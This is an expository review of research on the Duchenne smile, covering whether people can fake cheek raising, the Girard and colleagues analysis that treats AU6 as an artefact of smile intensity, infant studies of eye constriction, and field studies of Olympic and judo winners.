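The criterion is useful for catching deception only if people find it hard to raise their cheeks on purpose. Someone hiding distress behind a smile would then be able to pull up the lip corners (AU12) but usually not raise the cheeks (AU6). To test Ekman's claim that most people lack this control, researchers have asked volunteers to raise their cheeks, copy a Duchenne smile or pretend to be amused. The results differ widely, partly because the studies used different tasks.

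### Two routes from the brain to the face

The usual explanation is that signals for deliberate and emotional movements reach the face by different routes. Hager (1983), in *Asymmetries in facial actions*, his thesis under Ekman, traced deliberate movements to the pyramidal system. This system carries signals from the motor cortex, the strip of the brain's surface that controls voluntary movement. Signals for spontaneous emotional movements take other pathways, which Frank and colleagues trace to areas below the cortex. Both routes end at the same facial nerve, so one muscle can receive signals from either.

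Patients with brain damage provide evidence that voluntary and spontaneous smiles depend on at least partly separate routes in the brain. A stroke that damages the voluntary route can leave a patient unable to raise one corner of the mouth when asked to smile, although both corners rise when the patient is amused. Damage elsewhere in the brain can have the opposite effect, so that the patient smiles evenly on request but lopsidedly when amused.

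These cases do not show that the voluntary route fails to reach AU6. The lip corners also receive commands by both routes, yet nearly everyone can smile on request. Most of the cases concern the mouth, because the muscles around the eyes receive voluntary commands from both halves of the brain and usually keep working after a stroke in one half. The cases also do not show that healthy people use only one route at a time, since someone who exaggerates a smile at a mildly funny joke may well use both.

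Supporters of the criterion must therefore also claim that the voluntary route controls the outer eye muscle poorly. Krumhuber (2007), in *Temporal aspects of facial displays*, gives the usual argument that people use the muscles of the upper face much less in learned activities than those of the lower face. Because this argument is as much about practice as anatomy, some people may have learned to raise their cheeks at will. The neural evidence was also far from complete when Matsumoto and Lee reviewed it in *Consciousness, Volition, and the Neuropsychology of Facial Expressions of Emotion* and concluded that there was "still much work to do".

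Healthy people have limited control over their smiles. In *Inhibiting Facial Expressions*, participants watched funny videos while trying to show no amusement, and the muscles in their cheek region were still more active than when they watched neutral videos. But this experiment tested whether people can stop a movement, and they may be unable to stop a movement they can easily make. For example, everyone blinks involuntarily, and nearly everyone can also blink on purpose.

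### Where the low estimate comes from

Krumhuber, citing a 1980 paper by Ekman, Roper and Hager, reports that 80 per cent of people cannot contract the outer eye muscle at will. Perron and Roy-Charland report earlier estimates that 10 to 20 per cent can. All three works they cite for this range are by Ekman or his collaborators, so the low estimate rests largely on one research group.

In a 1980 paper in Child Development, Ekman, Roper and Hager tested children's ability to make particular facial movements on request. Hager later asked adult women to make similar movements, either describing a movement in words or showing them a model to imitate.

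This is a hard test of AU6, because the person has to find one muscle and move it without the others that usually move with it. Someone who fails may still raise their cheeks when faking a whole smile. Children may also have less control over their faces than adults. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often adults leave out AU6 when they are trying to deceive someone.

### Asking adults for one movement at a time

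In a 2010 study, Gosselin, Perron and Beaupré asked adults to make single facial movements. According to Perron and Roy-Charland, 60 per cent of the adults could activate the cheek raiser, three to six times the earlier estimates.

Girard and colleagues report that many participants trying to make only AU6 also pulled up their lip corners. Many of those trying to make only AU12 also raised their cheeks, and they were more likely to do so when they pulled their lip corners up harder.

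The 60 per cent figure therefore probably does not mean that six in ten adults can raise their cheeks while keeping the mouth still. An unwanted smile is a mistake in a test of muscle control, but it does not matter to someone pretending to be happy, who wants to smile anyway.

### Posing amusement for a prize

Krumhuber and Manstead (2009), in *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, compared people's smiles when they were amused with their smiles when they pretended to be. Krumhuber's thesis describes the experiment in detail. Thirty-two students at Cardiff University first saw six amusing items (two jokes, a cartoon and three film clips). They then looked at six dull pictures of objects and tried to smile so convincingly that someone watching the recording would think they had seen something funny. The researchers promised £10 to whoever made the most convincing smiles. They hid the camera in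 a bookshelf, although the students knew they would be filmed.

The researchers took the first smile from each item, and two trained coders scored the resulting 384 smiles with FACS. AU6 appeared in 70 per cent of the spontaneous smiles and 83 per cent of the posed ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one the criterion predicts. An observer who relied on AU6 to identify amusement would have misclassified 83 per cent of the posed smiles and 30 per cent of the spontaneous ones.

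Enjoyment alone does not explain the students' posed Duchenne smiles. After each item, they rated five feelings, including amusement and happiness, from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the ratings into one positive emotion score. This score averaged 3.74 for spontaneous Duchenne smiles and 1.94 for posed ones.

Across both conditions, the students reported more positive emotion with Duchenne smiles (2.84) than with non-Duchenne smiles (1.43). This also seems to favour the criterion, but the real gap in feeling was probably smaller. The scale started at 1, yet posed non-Duchenne smiles averaged 0.55, which makes sense only if the researchers counted students who made no smile of that kind as zeros. Non-Duchenne smiles were rarer, so the zeros would have lowered their average more.

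The posed Duchenne smiles were also stronger than the spontaneous ones, with an average AU12 intensity of 3.37 against 2.85. Krumhuber concluded that the students had faked the Duchenne smile by smiling hard, which also activated the muscles of the upper face. AU6 may not have occurred in some of these smiles, since a strong AU12 can lift the cheeks enough to mislead a coder. If so, the 83 per cent figure overstates the students' control over the eye muscle. This would do little to help an observer spot the fakes, though, because the cheeks would look raised either way.

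The order of the tasks may also have helped the students. They always posed after the amusing items, because Krumhuber did not want to draw attention to their faces beforehand. Posing amusement may be easier for someone who has just smiled at six funny things.

### Acting out a feeling and copying a photograph

Jarrett describes an acting task in which Gunnery, Hall and Ruben (2013) had 96 students smile into a camera while imagining that they felt real pleasure, for example at a good exam grade, or that they were faking it, for example over a gift they didn't like. Two experienced coders classed 28 per cent of the smiles as Duchenne smiles. The rate was 31 per cent when students imagined real pleasure and 24 per cent when they imagined faking it. Because the students were acting in both cases, the seven-point gap does not show how much real happiness increases the rate of AU6.

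The students then tried to copy two photographs, one of a Duchenne smile and one of a smile without the crinkled eyes. Seventy-one per cent succeeded with the Duchenne smile and 69 per cent with the other, so leaving out the eye muscle was about as hard as using it. Some of those who failed to copy the second photograph may have raised their cheeks without meaning to, as many of the adults in the 2010 study did.

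Students who produced Duchenne smiles in one task tended to produce them in the others. These students also thought they had done well and said they could fake expressions in daily life. This suggests that producing the smile is a skill that varies from person to person, and that people have some idea of whether they have it.

Jarrett points out that the students were not actually unhappy, so the experiment does not show how easily people can fake a Duchenne smile while upset. Ekman's 1988 study provides some evidence on this, because the student nurses still made some smiles with AU6 while hiding their distress. Jarrett also notes that the acting tasks may underestimate people's ability, because the students had no reward for being convincing and nobody had told them to use their eyes.

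### Why the percentages differ so much

The table lists the main results. Two rows count smiles and the others count people.

| Study | Task | Result for AU6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ekman, Roper and Hager | Children make single facial movements on request | About 20% of people could do it |
| Gosselin, Perron and Beaupré | Adults make single facial movements on request | 60% of people could do it |
| Gunnery, Hall and Ruben | Students copy a photograph of a Duchenne smile | 71% of people could do it |
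| Gunnery, Hall and Ruben | Students act out faked pleasure | 24% of smiles included it |
| Krumhuber and Manstead | Students pose amusement for a prize | 83% of smiles included it |

Raising the cheeks alone is harder than raising them as part of a smile, because AU6 and AU12 tend to occur together. This probably explains why the tests of single movements gave lower figures than the copying task, although the 1980 test also involved children.

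People who can raise their cheeks at will also may not do so unprompted. Most of the students in the 2013 study could copy a Duchenne smile when they had one in front of them, but fewer than a quarter of their faked smiles included AU6 when nobody had mentioned the eyes.

The gap between 24 and 83 per cent is harder to explain, since both figures come from students who were pretending. The most likely reason is that the smiles differed in strength. The Cardiff students were imitating amusement and had a prize to win, so they had good reason to smile broadly. A person thanking someone for an unwanted gift would more naturally give a small, polite smile. The two teams of coders may also have applied different standards to strong smiles.

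### What defenders can reply

A weaker form of Ekman's claim still holds, because some people apparently cannot raise their cheeks on purpose. Forty per cent of the adults in the 2010 study failed to do so, and 29 per cent of the students in the 2013 study failed to copy the Duchenne smile. AU6 would be more informative in the smile of someone known to lack the skill, but an observer rarely knows this about a stranger. Even someone without the skill might appear to raise their cheeks by smiling hard.

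People who can make a Duchenne smile on purpose may also be better at deceiving others. Gunnery and Hall had participants try to persuade others to drink a pleasant juice and an unpleasant one, and those with this skill were more persuasive. Their use of the smile partly explained their success with the pleasant juice but not with the unpleasant one, so the skill may go along with a broader talent for controlling one's expression.

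Someone who cannot raise their cheeks (AU6) at will could instead narrow their eyes with the lid tightener (AU7), which is under voluntary control. This may fool children more often than adults. In *Recognition of Enjoyment Smiles*, children judging whether smiles were real made little distinction between AU6 and AU7, while adults distinguished them well.

Defenders also argue that a faked Duchenne smile differs from a real one in other ways, such as its timing. Paul Ekman Group accepts that people can make movements that resemble an emotional expression, but maintains that the result "will differ detectably" from a felt one. Krumhuber found some support for this when she asked 52 students to rate how genuine a selection of the Cardiff smiles looked, from 1 to 7. Posed Duchenne smiles averaged 3.71. Spontaneous ones averaged 4.83 when the smiler had reported strong positive emotion and 4.42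 when the emotion was moderate. The posed and spontaneous smiles were about equally strong and all included AU6, so the viewers must have noticed something else. This supports Ekman's view that felt smiles look different, but it also means that AU6 alone was not enough to identify them.

Defenders can also cite brain recordings that support Ekman's idea that posing an emotion can bring on some of the feeling. In *Voluntary Smiling Changes Regional Brain Activity*, Ekman and Davidson (1993) reported that the two kinds of smile came with the same two patterns of brain activity, whether deliberate or involuntary. They suggested that people can deliberately produce some of the bodily changes of spontaneous pleasure, in which case some posed smiles are partly felt. But the result also weakens the brain evidence for the criterion, because the pattern that Ekman and colleagues (1990) recorded while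 women watched pleasant films might reflect facial movement as well as enjoyment.

When someone has a reason to look happy, AU6 may mean that they are happy, smiling hard or skilled at moving the muscle, and an observer cannot tell which from AU6 alone. The absence of AU6 is not good evidence of pretence either, since 30 per cent of the spontaneous smiles in the Cardiff experiment lacked it. AU6 should be more informative when a person has no reason to pretend, such as when watching a film alone, because they are then less likely to be raising their cheeks deliberately.

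## Smile strength as a rival explanation

Critics of the criterion argue that the cheek raiser (AU6) mostly accompanies strong smiles, whatever caused them. Happy people may smile harder than unhappy ones and so raise their cheeks more often, even if AU6 has no separate connection with happiness. In that case, studies that compared Duchenne smiles with other smiles would largely have been comparing strong smiles with weak ones. Krumhuber and Manstead proposed this in 2009, after their students faked Duchenne smiles by smiling hard. Girard and colleagues call it the artefact hypothesis, because it treats AU6 as a side effect of a hard pull on the lip corners (AU12).

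### A difference in strength in the 1993 study

The pattern appears in one of the criterion's founding papers. Frank and colleagues selected one smile with AU6 and one without from each of 44 women, choosing at random from the first three of each kind that she made during pleasant films. The smiles with AU6 were stronger, with an average AU12 intensity of 3.07 (standard deviation 1.17), against 1.77 (0.74) for those without. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen smile with AU6 would be stronger than a randomly chosen smile without it about four times in five.

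Frank and colleagues put these figures in a footnote because they were studying how long smiles last. They found that strength was unrelated to duration, so the difference in strength did little harm to their main result. It matters much more for the claim that AU6 shows happiness. In the two experiments that supplied the smiles, Duchenne smiles tracked the women's enjoyment better than smiling in general did, but a count of strong smiles might have tracked it just as well. Testing this requires an analysis that includes both strength and AU6.

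### Four tasks and 751 smiles

Girard and colleagues carried out such an analysis in 2019. Krumhuber and Manstead had compared real amusement only with feigned amusement, so Girard and colleagues also looked at smiles during unpleasant experiences. They used the BP4D+ recordings of 136 people, aged 18 to 30, during the joke, song, dart and ice-water tasks. They counted each unbroken run of video frames with AU12 as one smile, which gave 751 smiles lasting from a tenth of a second to 20 seconds.

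For each smile, the researchers recorded the peak intensities of AU6 and AU12 and how amused the person reported feeling during that task. The full intensity scale was more likely than a yes-or-no label to reveal any value in AU6. But peak scores discard timing, so they can't distinguish a smile in which the cheeks rose late from one in which both muscles peaked together. Ekman and Friesen had proposed peaking together as one of the markers of a felt smile.

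Three correlations summarize the data:

- AU6 and AU12: 0.64
- AU6 and amusement: 0.21
- AU12 and amusement: 0.28

Stronger smiles came with much more cheek raising. Cheek raising (AU6) and lip corner pulling (AU12) were both only weakly related to amusement, and the relation was stronger for AU12, which should be uninformative under the criterion.

Girard and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how one measure changes with another while holding other measures constant. They expressed every measure in standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.22 for AU6 means that amusement is 0.22 standard deviations higher on average when AU6 is one standard deviation higher. The table shows the coefficients before and after they added smile strength to the model. The ranges in brackets contain the most credible values.

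| Prediction | Ignoring AU12 | Holding AU12 constant |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement from AU6 | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.17) |
| AU6 from amusement | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.11) |

Among smiles of equal strength, raised cheeks were only a slight sign of amusement, and more amused people raised their cheeks barely more than others did. The coefficient in the first row fell by 64 per cent and the one in the second by 79 per cent. AU12 still predicted both amusement (coefficient 0.25) and AU6 (0.63).

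These results leave open whether AU6 has an effect of its own. Girard and colleagues had decided to treat any coefficient between −0.05 and 0.05 as too small to matter in practice. The credible range for AU6 in the first row lies only partly inside that band, so by their rule they could neither accept nor reject an effect. Their conclusion that AU6 "may just be an artifact of intense smiles" is suitably cautious. An effect as large as 0.17 remains possible, though it would still be smaller than their estimate for smile strength.

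### Why the effect of AU6 shrinks

The three correlations are enough to reproduce most of this result by hand. When two measures predict a third, and all three are in standard deviations, the coefficient for AU6 is:

(AU6–amusement correlation − AU12–amusement correlation × AU6–AU12 correlation) / (1 − AU6–AU12 correlation²)

= (0.21 − 0.28 × 0.64) / (1 − 0.64²) = 0.031 / 0.590 ≈ 0.05

The product in the top line, 0.28 × 0.64, is about 0.18, which is the correlation AU6 would have with amusement if the cheeks simply followed the strength of the smile. The observed correlation is 0.21, so smile strength accounts for most of it and leaves only 0.03 for AU6 itself. The bottom line shows that about 59 per cent of the variation in AU6 is independent of AU12, but this independent part is almost unrelated to amusement.

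For AU12, the same calculation gives:

(0.28 − 0.21 × 0.64) / (1 − 0.64²) = 0.146 / 0.590 ≈ 0.25

The published coefficients are 0.08 and 0.25. The small difference for AU6 probably arises because the published model includes several other terms.

Correcting for random coding error does not make AU6 look more useful, even though the coders measured it less reliably than AU12. With their agreement scores of 0.70 for AU6 and 0.84 for AU12 as rough reliabilities, the standard correction for measurement error raises the correlation with amusement to about 0.25 for AU6 and 0.31 for AU12. But it also raises the correlation between the two movements to about 0.83, so the coefficient for AU6 falls to about zero.

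Systematic error is harder to rule out. If coders sometimes mistook the bulge of a strong smile for AU6, the correlation of 0.64 is too high, and the true link between AU6 and amusement is unknown. Girard and colleagues think the link between AU6 and AU12 is real, because the FACS manual explains how to tell whether a strong AU12 includes AU6. This argument is weak on its own, since coders may not always follow the instructions correctly. The 2010 experiment by Gosselin and colleagues is better evidence, because adults trying to make only AU12 were more likely to add AU6 as they pulled their lip corners harder.

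### How much the two movements explain

The correlations also show how little both movements together reveal about amusement. The share of variation explained is each coefficient multiplied by its correlation with amusement, added together:

0.05 × 0.21 + 0.25 × 0.28 ≈ 0.08

AU6 and AU12 together account for about 8 per cent of the variance in amusement. AU12 alone accounts for 7.8 per cent (0.28²), so adding AU6 contributes about 0.2 percentage points.

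Girard and colleagues give a much higher figure of 30 per cent and attribute it to the intensities of the two movements and the person's sex. But their model also includes an interaction, which lets the effect of one movement depend on the strength of the other, and it lets each participant have their own average level of amusement and their own link between face and feeling. The coefficients for sex and for the interaction are both 0.07, so they add only about one percentage point. The other 20 points or so almost certainly come from differences between participants, some of whom, for instance, may have rated every task as fun.

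The 8 per cent figure is more relevant to reading a stranger's smile. The model could estimate each person's habits from several smiles, but an observer or program seeing a face for the first time cannot. Differences in these habits also help to explain why studies that follow one person through several amusing moments find much higher correlations between smiling and amusement, because comparing a smile with the same person's other smiles removes much of the variation between people.

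The same caution applies to Girard and colleagues' second model, which explained 51 per cent of the variation in AU6. They credit AU12 with about half of the variation, but a correlation of 0.64 implies 41 per cent. The other 10 percentage points probably come from differences between people, some of whom may raise their cheeks more readily than others at the same strength of smile.

### Strong smiles and weak ones

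The interaction gives defenders of the criterion some support. AU6 intensity made no difference to predicted amusement when AU12 was weak, but more intense AU6 went with more amusement when AU12 was strong. As a rough estimate from the coefficients, the effect of AU6 is 0.01 (0.08 − 0.07) for a smile one standard deviation weaker than average and 0.15 (0.08 + 0.07) for a smile one standard deviation stronger. The credible range for the interaction runs from 0.01 to 0.14, so the interaction may be real but very small.

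This result counts against Ekman's advice to treat missing eye-muscle activity as a clue only in slight and moderate smiles. In these data, AU6 provided no information about amusement in weak smiles. Any information it did provide was in strong smiles, where coders have the most trouble seeing it. A polite-looking smile without raised cheeks was therefore not good evidence that the person felt no amusement. Girard and colleagues warn that inferences about feelings from AU6 will often be wrong, especially when AU12 is weak.

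### The 2021 reanalysis

Girard and colleagues' 2021 paper tested more hypotheses, but its analysis of how people felt used the same 751 smiles, so its similar result is not an independent replication.

*"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All* (Spice, 2021), a news article from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that Duchenne smiles made up 90 per cent of the smiles that occurred when people reported positive emotion, and 80 per cent of those that occurred when they reported none. The first figure is close to the earlier one from Frank and colleagues, who put the ratio of Duchenne to other smiles in Ekman's pleasant situations at seven to one, or about 88 per cent Duchenne. The new data depart from the criterion mainly in the second figure. AU6 was so common in this sample that its presence could hardly distinguish smiles with reported positive emotion from smiles without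 it.

In the joke task, eye constriction had no statistically significant effect once Girard and colleagues held other features constant. The task was designed to cause amusement, so the criterion should have had its best chance there. The result doesn't rule out an effect, though, because 751 smiles divided among four tasks leaves fewer than 200 per task on average, and if nearly everyone enjoyed the joke, there would have been little variation in amusement for AU6 to track. Pooling the tasks can also create a correlation that is absent within each one. If people smile harder and raise their cheeks more at a joke than in ice water, AU6 will correlate with amusement across all the smiles even if, among people hearing the joke, it is unrelated to who enjoyed it most.

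### What causes what

Regression shows which measures go together but not which one causes another, and the direction of cause matters in practice for the criterion. Three simple diagrams, with arrows pointing from cause to effect, imply different patterns of correlation. In each diagram, one pair of measures has no arrow between them, and their correlation should equal the product of the other two correlations.

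| Diagram | Prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| AU6 ← amusement → AU12 | AU6 and AU12 correlate at 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Amusement → AU6 → AU12 | Amusement and AU12 correlate at 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Amusement → AU12 → AU6 | Amusement and AU6 correlate at 0.18 | 0.21 |

If amusement drove the two muscles separately, as the criterion is often taken to imply, they would hardly correlate in these data. They do correlate, so something other than amusement must link them. If amusement worked mainly through the eyes, its link to the mouth would be weaker than it is. Only the diagram in which amusement strengthens the smile, and the strong smile raises the cheeks, comes close to what was observed.

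A close fit does not prove that a strong smile physically causes AU6. Amusement might instead increase a general command to smile that drives both muscles, with AU12 following the command more closely than AU6. The three correlations fit this exactly if the command correlates at 0.30 with amusement, 0.92 with AU12 and 0.69 with AU6. Both AU6 and AU12 would then be imperfect signs of the same command, and AU6 would not be an artefact of AU12. Girard and colleagues leave the mechanism open but suggest some anatomical or motor dependency between the muscles.

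Under either mechanism, AU6 can be evidence of amusement even if it adds almost nothing once smile strength is known. If amusement usually makes people smile harder, and hard smiles raise the cheeks, then raised cheeks above a surgical mask suggest a strong smile, and therefore amusement. Without the mask, the mouth shows the smile's strength directly and the cheeks add almost nothing. The early experiments that recorded only whether AU6 was present also lacked a direct measure of smile strength. Their finding that Duchenne smiles accompany enjoyment may be correct even if the eye muscle is not the reason.

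AU6 is misleading when people smile strongly for reasons other than happiness. A receptionist who greets every guest with a broad smile will raise their cheeks each time, and the criterion will classify every smile as felt. The students who posed amusement for a prize in Krumhuber and Manstead's experiment also smiled strongly for a reason other than happiness. The criterion can also miss real happiness, because a quiet person who is pleased by a letter may smile only faintly, without raising their cheeks.

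Alcohol may also separate Duchenne smiles from reported feelings. In *Alcohol and Emotion* (2025), Caumiant, Kang and colleagues had 60 young adults drink alcohol in one laboratory session and a non-alcoholic drink in another. They drank in groups of three and knew which drink they were having. Their facial expressions matched their reported emotions when they were sober but diverged from them when they were intoxicated. Alcohol increased Duchenne smiling by 20 per cent more than their reported emotions could explain. Perhaps they felt pleasure that they did not report, or perhaps alcohol made their faces more expressive. Only the first explanation would preserve the criterion, and we cannot tell from the smiles alone which is correct.

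The weak correlation of 0.28 between AU12 and amusement suggests that strong smiles often have other causes, although the correlation is weak partly because a single rating covered all the smiles in a task. Girard and colleagues conclude that researchers should always measure AU12 intensity when they study Duchenne smiles. They also argue that theories treating the Duchenne smile as the universal expression of positive emotion may have less support than their proponents believed, because much of the older evidence did not account for smile strength.

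### Eye constriction as an intensifier

In a related view, Daniel Messinger and his collaborators propose that AU6 has its own meaning as a sign of how intense an expression is, whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. They base this on Darwin, who linked eye constriction, which AU6 produces, to both joyful smiling and weeping. They have tested it mainly on infants, who are too young to pose expressions.

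For *Infant Smiling Dynamics and Perceived Positive Emotion* (2008), Messinger, Cassel and colleagues filmed five infants, aged five to six months, playing face to face with their mothers. FACS coders scored one still image per second from each infant's longest clear stretch of smiling. The intensity of AU6 rose and fell with that of AU12, with an average correlation of 0.88 and a minimum of 0.80. Messinger and colleagues concluded that eye constriction is a graded index of smile strength, not simply a feature that is present or absent. The sample was tiny, and all five smiles were long Duchenne smiles, so we can learn from them how the muscles move together in such smiles but little about short or weak ones.

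In *Darwin's Duchenne*, Mattson, Cohn and colleagues (2013) also studied negative expressions. They recorded 12 six-month-olds during three minutes of play with a parent, then two minutes in which the parent stopped responding and kept a blank face, which usually upsets infants. Software trained on human FACS codes measured smiles, eye constriction (AU6) and cry-faces, which are open-mouthed expressions with the lips stretched sideways. The table gives the average share of each expression that included AU6.

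| Expression | During play | During the blank face |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 64% | 34% |
| Cry-faces | 36% | 70% |

Eye constriction (AU6) was more common in smiles when the infants were enjoying themselves and in cry-faces when they were distressed. Both expressions were also stronger when AU6 was present. Smiles averaged 3.07 in strength with it and 2.61 without it, while cry-faces averaged 3.61 with it and 3.16 without it.

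The 34 per cent in the table needs caution because the infants smiled for only 2 per cent of the blank-face period, about two and a half seconds each. Mattson and colleagues also compared all the smiles in each period without matching them for strength. Play may have produced more AU6 only because it produced stronger smiles, the same problem as in the adult studies.

Their second study looked at pain, using YouTube videos of 24 infants, half aged six months and half twelve months, in the ten seconds after a vaccination. The infants showed cry-faces for half of that time, and 87 per cent of their cry-face time included AU6, the action of the muscle that Duchenne associated with true affection.

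These findings do not contradict the criterion outright, because it requires AU6 together with AU12, and a cry-face is not a smile. A defender can accept that the mouth shows which emotion is present and the eyes show how strong it is, so that a Duchenne smile indicates strong happiness. But on this intensifier view, a smile without AU6 suggests only that the happiness is mild, whereas under the criterion it suggests that the happiness is absent or pretended.

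Mattson and colleagues do not expect the intensifier view to hold for every emotion, since adults open their eyes wide in fear and anger. The researchers leave disgust and sadness to future work. Because the infants could not report their feelings, the researchers inferred the intensity of emotion from the situation and the strength of the expression. This makes it hard to separate a strong feeling from a strong movement.

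Some of the support comes from viewers' judgments of other people's expressions. The Swaddle's *Certain Facial Expressions May Universally Convey Sincerity, Intensity* describes an experiment by Messinger and researchers at Western University in Canada, which found that wrinkles around the eyes make smiles and expressions of pain and sadness seem more intense and sincere. That explains why Duchenne smiles persuade people, but viewers can agree and still be wrong about the feeling. They may also be responding partly to the mouth. Jarrett reports that in the 2013 study by Gunnery, Hall and Ruben, Duchenne smiles looked more genuine largely because the mouths were more expressive.

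Adults provide a more direct test because they can rate their own feelings. If AU6 indicates how intense a positive feeling is, then people who raise their cheeks more at the same joke should report more amusement than people whose smiles are otherwise alike. In the 2021 data from Girard and colleagues, this difference was not statistically significant.

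## Smiles in pain, embarrassment, victory and company

The criterion can go wrong when people make a Duchenne smile without being happy, or are happy without making one. Researchers have looked for the first error in people who were tickled, hurt, embarrassed or grieving, and for the second in athletes who had just won.

### Raised cheeks without happiness

Tickling makes many people smile whether or not they enjoy it. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, Harris and Alvarado (2005) compared the faces of 84 people as they were tickled, listened to comedy and felt pain from icy water. Tickling produced Duchenne smiles, but it also produced movements that usually go with negative emotions, and people reported both pleasure and displeasure. Harris and Alvarado concluded that a ticklish smile may have no closer connection to merriment than "crying when cutting onions has to sorrow and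 sadness".

Since the volunteers felt some pleasure, their smiles were not clear cases of Duchenne smiles without happiness. Ekman's group might also have classed many of them as masking smiles because they showed traces of negative emotion. The tickling results are therefore evidence mainly against the short version of the criterion, in which AU6 and AU12 together are enough to identify felt happiness, regardless of other facial movements.

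Pain and sadness are harder cases for the criterion because AU6 can be part of the unpleasant expression itself. Penn State's textbook chapter *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions* lists the action units that emotion researchers assign to each expression. The code for pain includes AU6 along with a lowered brow, a wrinkled nose and tight lips, and the code for sadness also includes AU6. If a patient winces as a nurse removes a dressing, and smiles to show that she is all right, the wince raises her cheeks and the polite smile pulls up her lip corners, so a coder records a Duchenne smile. Girard and colleagues' volunteers smiled in pain with a hand in ice water.

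The evidence on embarrassment fits the criterion better. The psychologist Dacher Keltner (1995) used recordings of people who had moved their faces on instruction, an awkward task that left some embarrassed and others amused, and coded the 15 seconds of rest after each pose. According to Penn State, the embarrassed people looked down sooner and for longer, pressed their lips together, tried harder to hold back a smile, turned their heads away and touched their faces more. A later code for the expression combines AU12 with the lid tightener (AU7) and leaves out AU6, so a typical embarrassed smile is a non-Duchenne smile, but the code doesn't measure how many embarrassed people also raised their cheeks. Keltner acknowledged that the task was an unusual source of embarrassment, and that people may have touched their faces because of the sensors attached to them.

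Gaze and head position did much to distinguish embarrassment from amusement. Shown photographs of the full display, with the head turned and lowered, 51 per cent of viewers chose "embarrassment" from 14 labels when the person pictured was a woman and 56 per cent when it was a man. *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, published in Emotion Researcher by supporters of Ekman's general approach, describes expressions in general as sequences of facial and other movements that convey their message only together and over time. If so, an observer who looks only for AU6 and AU12 misses some of the best evidence.

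Grief provides another test, because a bereaved person can be unhappy in general and still have pleasant moments. *A study of laughter and dissociation* (Keltner and Bonanno, 1997) examined the laughter and smiles of bereaved adults six months after their loss. Laughter that involved the eye muscle was associated with reports of more enjoyment and less anger, while other laughter was not. In Teachers College's *Laughing in the Face of Death*, Bonanno says that people who showed genuine smiles and laughs while talking about their dead spouses grieved less over time. Laughing may have helped them, or those who were already recovering may have had more to laugh about. A widow's Duchenne smile may well be good evidence of a pleasant moment, but it doesn't show that she has stopped grieving.

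### Winners who did not smile

If happiness reliably produced Duchenne smiles, athletes should show them when they win. Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda (1995) observed Olympic gold medallists at their award ceremonies. Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols (2014), in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, report that the medallists smiled up to 76 per cent of the time while receiving their medals or greeting spectators, but only 10 per cent while waiting behind the podium and 3 per cent during the national anthem. The medallists who later described their feelings recalled being about equally happy throughout.

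Two other field studies compared how often people smiled when they were and were not interacting with others. Kraut and Johnston (1979) watched bowlers, ice hockey fans and pedestrians, and Ruiz-Belda and colleagues (2003) filmed bowlers and football fans. The table gives the probability of a smile as a percentage.

| People observed | Interacting | Not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers after a strike (1979) | 42 | 4 |
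| Ice hockey fans cheering their team (1979) | 27 | 12 |
| Pedestrians on a sunny day (1979) | 62 | 12 |
| Bowlers after a strike (2003) | 78 | 9 |
| Football fans after a goal (2003) | 70 | 7 |

Matsumoto and Willingham (2006) disputed this pattern. In photographs of judo fighters at the 2004 Athens Olympics, they found Duchenne smiles on 29 of 40 fighters who had just won a gold or bronze medal match. They argued that the presence of other people probably did not affect the fighters' first expressions after a match. Matsumoto later wrote that earlier evidence for universal expressions had all come from controlled laboratory experiments, and that the Athens study provided the missing evidence from outside the laboratory.

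Crivelli and colleagues objected that a sports photographer's pictures are an unsystematic sample, and that the Athens study did not separate moments of interaction from other moments. They therefore coded videos of judo winners frame by frame with FACS. Their first study covered the seven seconds after victory for 55 winners at a Spanish under-23 championship. Their second covered five seconds for 119 winners from 29 countries, all of whom had won by ippon, which ends a match instantly, like a knockout. The table shows how many winners made a Duchenne smile.

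| Match won | Spanish championship | International events |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal | 4 of 13 | 13 of 36 |
| Bronze medal | 3 of 13 | 4 of 16 |
| Preliminary round | 1 of 29 | 8 of 67 |
| All matches | 8 of 55 (15%) | 25 of 119 (21%) |

Even among medal winners, the rate was only 31 per cent across the two studies, compared with 73 per cent in Athens. Most winners opened their mouths or lowered their heads, perhaps because they were exhausted or straightening their uniforms before the referee's formal decision. The short recordings may also have missed later smiles, though both studies recorded for longer than the four seconds in which Ekman expects an expression to unfold.

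Of the 33 Duchenne smiles, 31 came while the fighter was facing the audience and gesturing to it, for example in greeting or triumph. In the second study, fighters who did this had 5.95 times the odds of a Duchenne smile, after adjusting for whether they had won a medal. Medal winners had 2.58 times the odds of other fighters, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

Crivelli and colleagues conclude that social interaction predicts Duchenne smiles and happiness does not. The evidence supports the first claim well, but the second much less. Every fighter in the studies had just won, so there were no unhappy people for comparison. Comparing medal winners with other winners could show only whether very happy people smiled more than happy people, and a result just short of statistical significance in 119 matches is weak evidence that they did not.

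The fighters' reports are also inconclusive. In the Spanish study, 20 medallists rated their happiness from 0 to 7. Those who had made a Duchenne smile averaged 6.33 and the others 5.29, a difference in the direction the criterion predicts (p = 0.08). Judging from the averages, only six of the 20 had made a Duchenne smile, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

A happier fighter may also be more likely to turn to the crowd and wave. Social interaction would then be partly a result of happiness, and adjusting for it would hide some of the effect of happiness on smiling. These studies show that most very happy people may not smile for several seconds, which weakens the case for concluding that someone who isn't smiling isn't happy. They can't show how often people make Duchenne smiles when they are unhappy.

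In The Conversation's *For many Olympic medalists, silver stings more than bronze*, researchers describe using software to code photographs of Olympic medallists. Gold medallists were far more likely to smile than the others, and so were athletes who had done better than expected. Winners also show joy in other ways. The Psychologist describes a study in which researchers looked for tears of joy in the winners of 446 individual gold medals at the 2012 and 2016 Games, both when they realised they had won and during their medal ceremonies.

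### Three explanations

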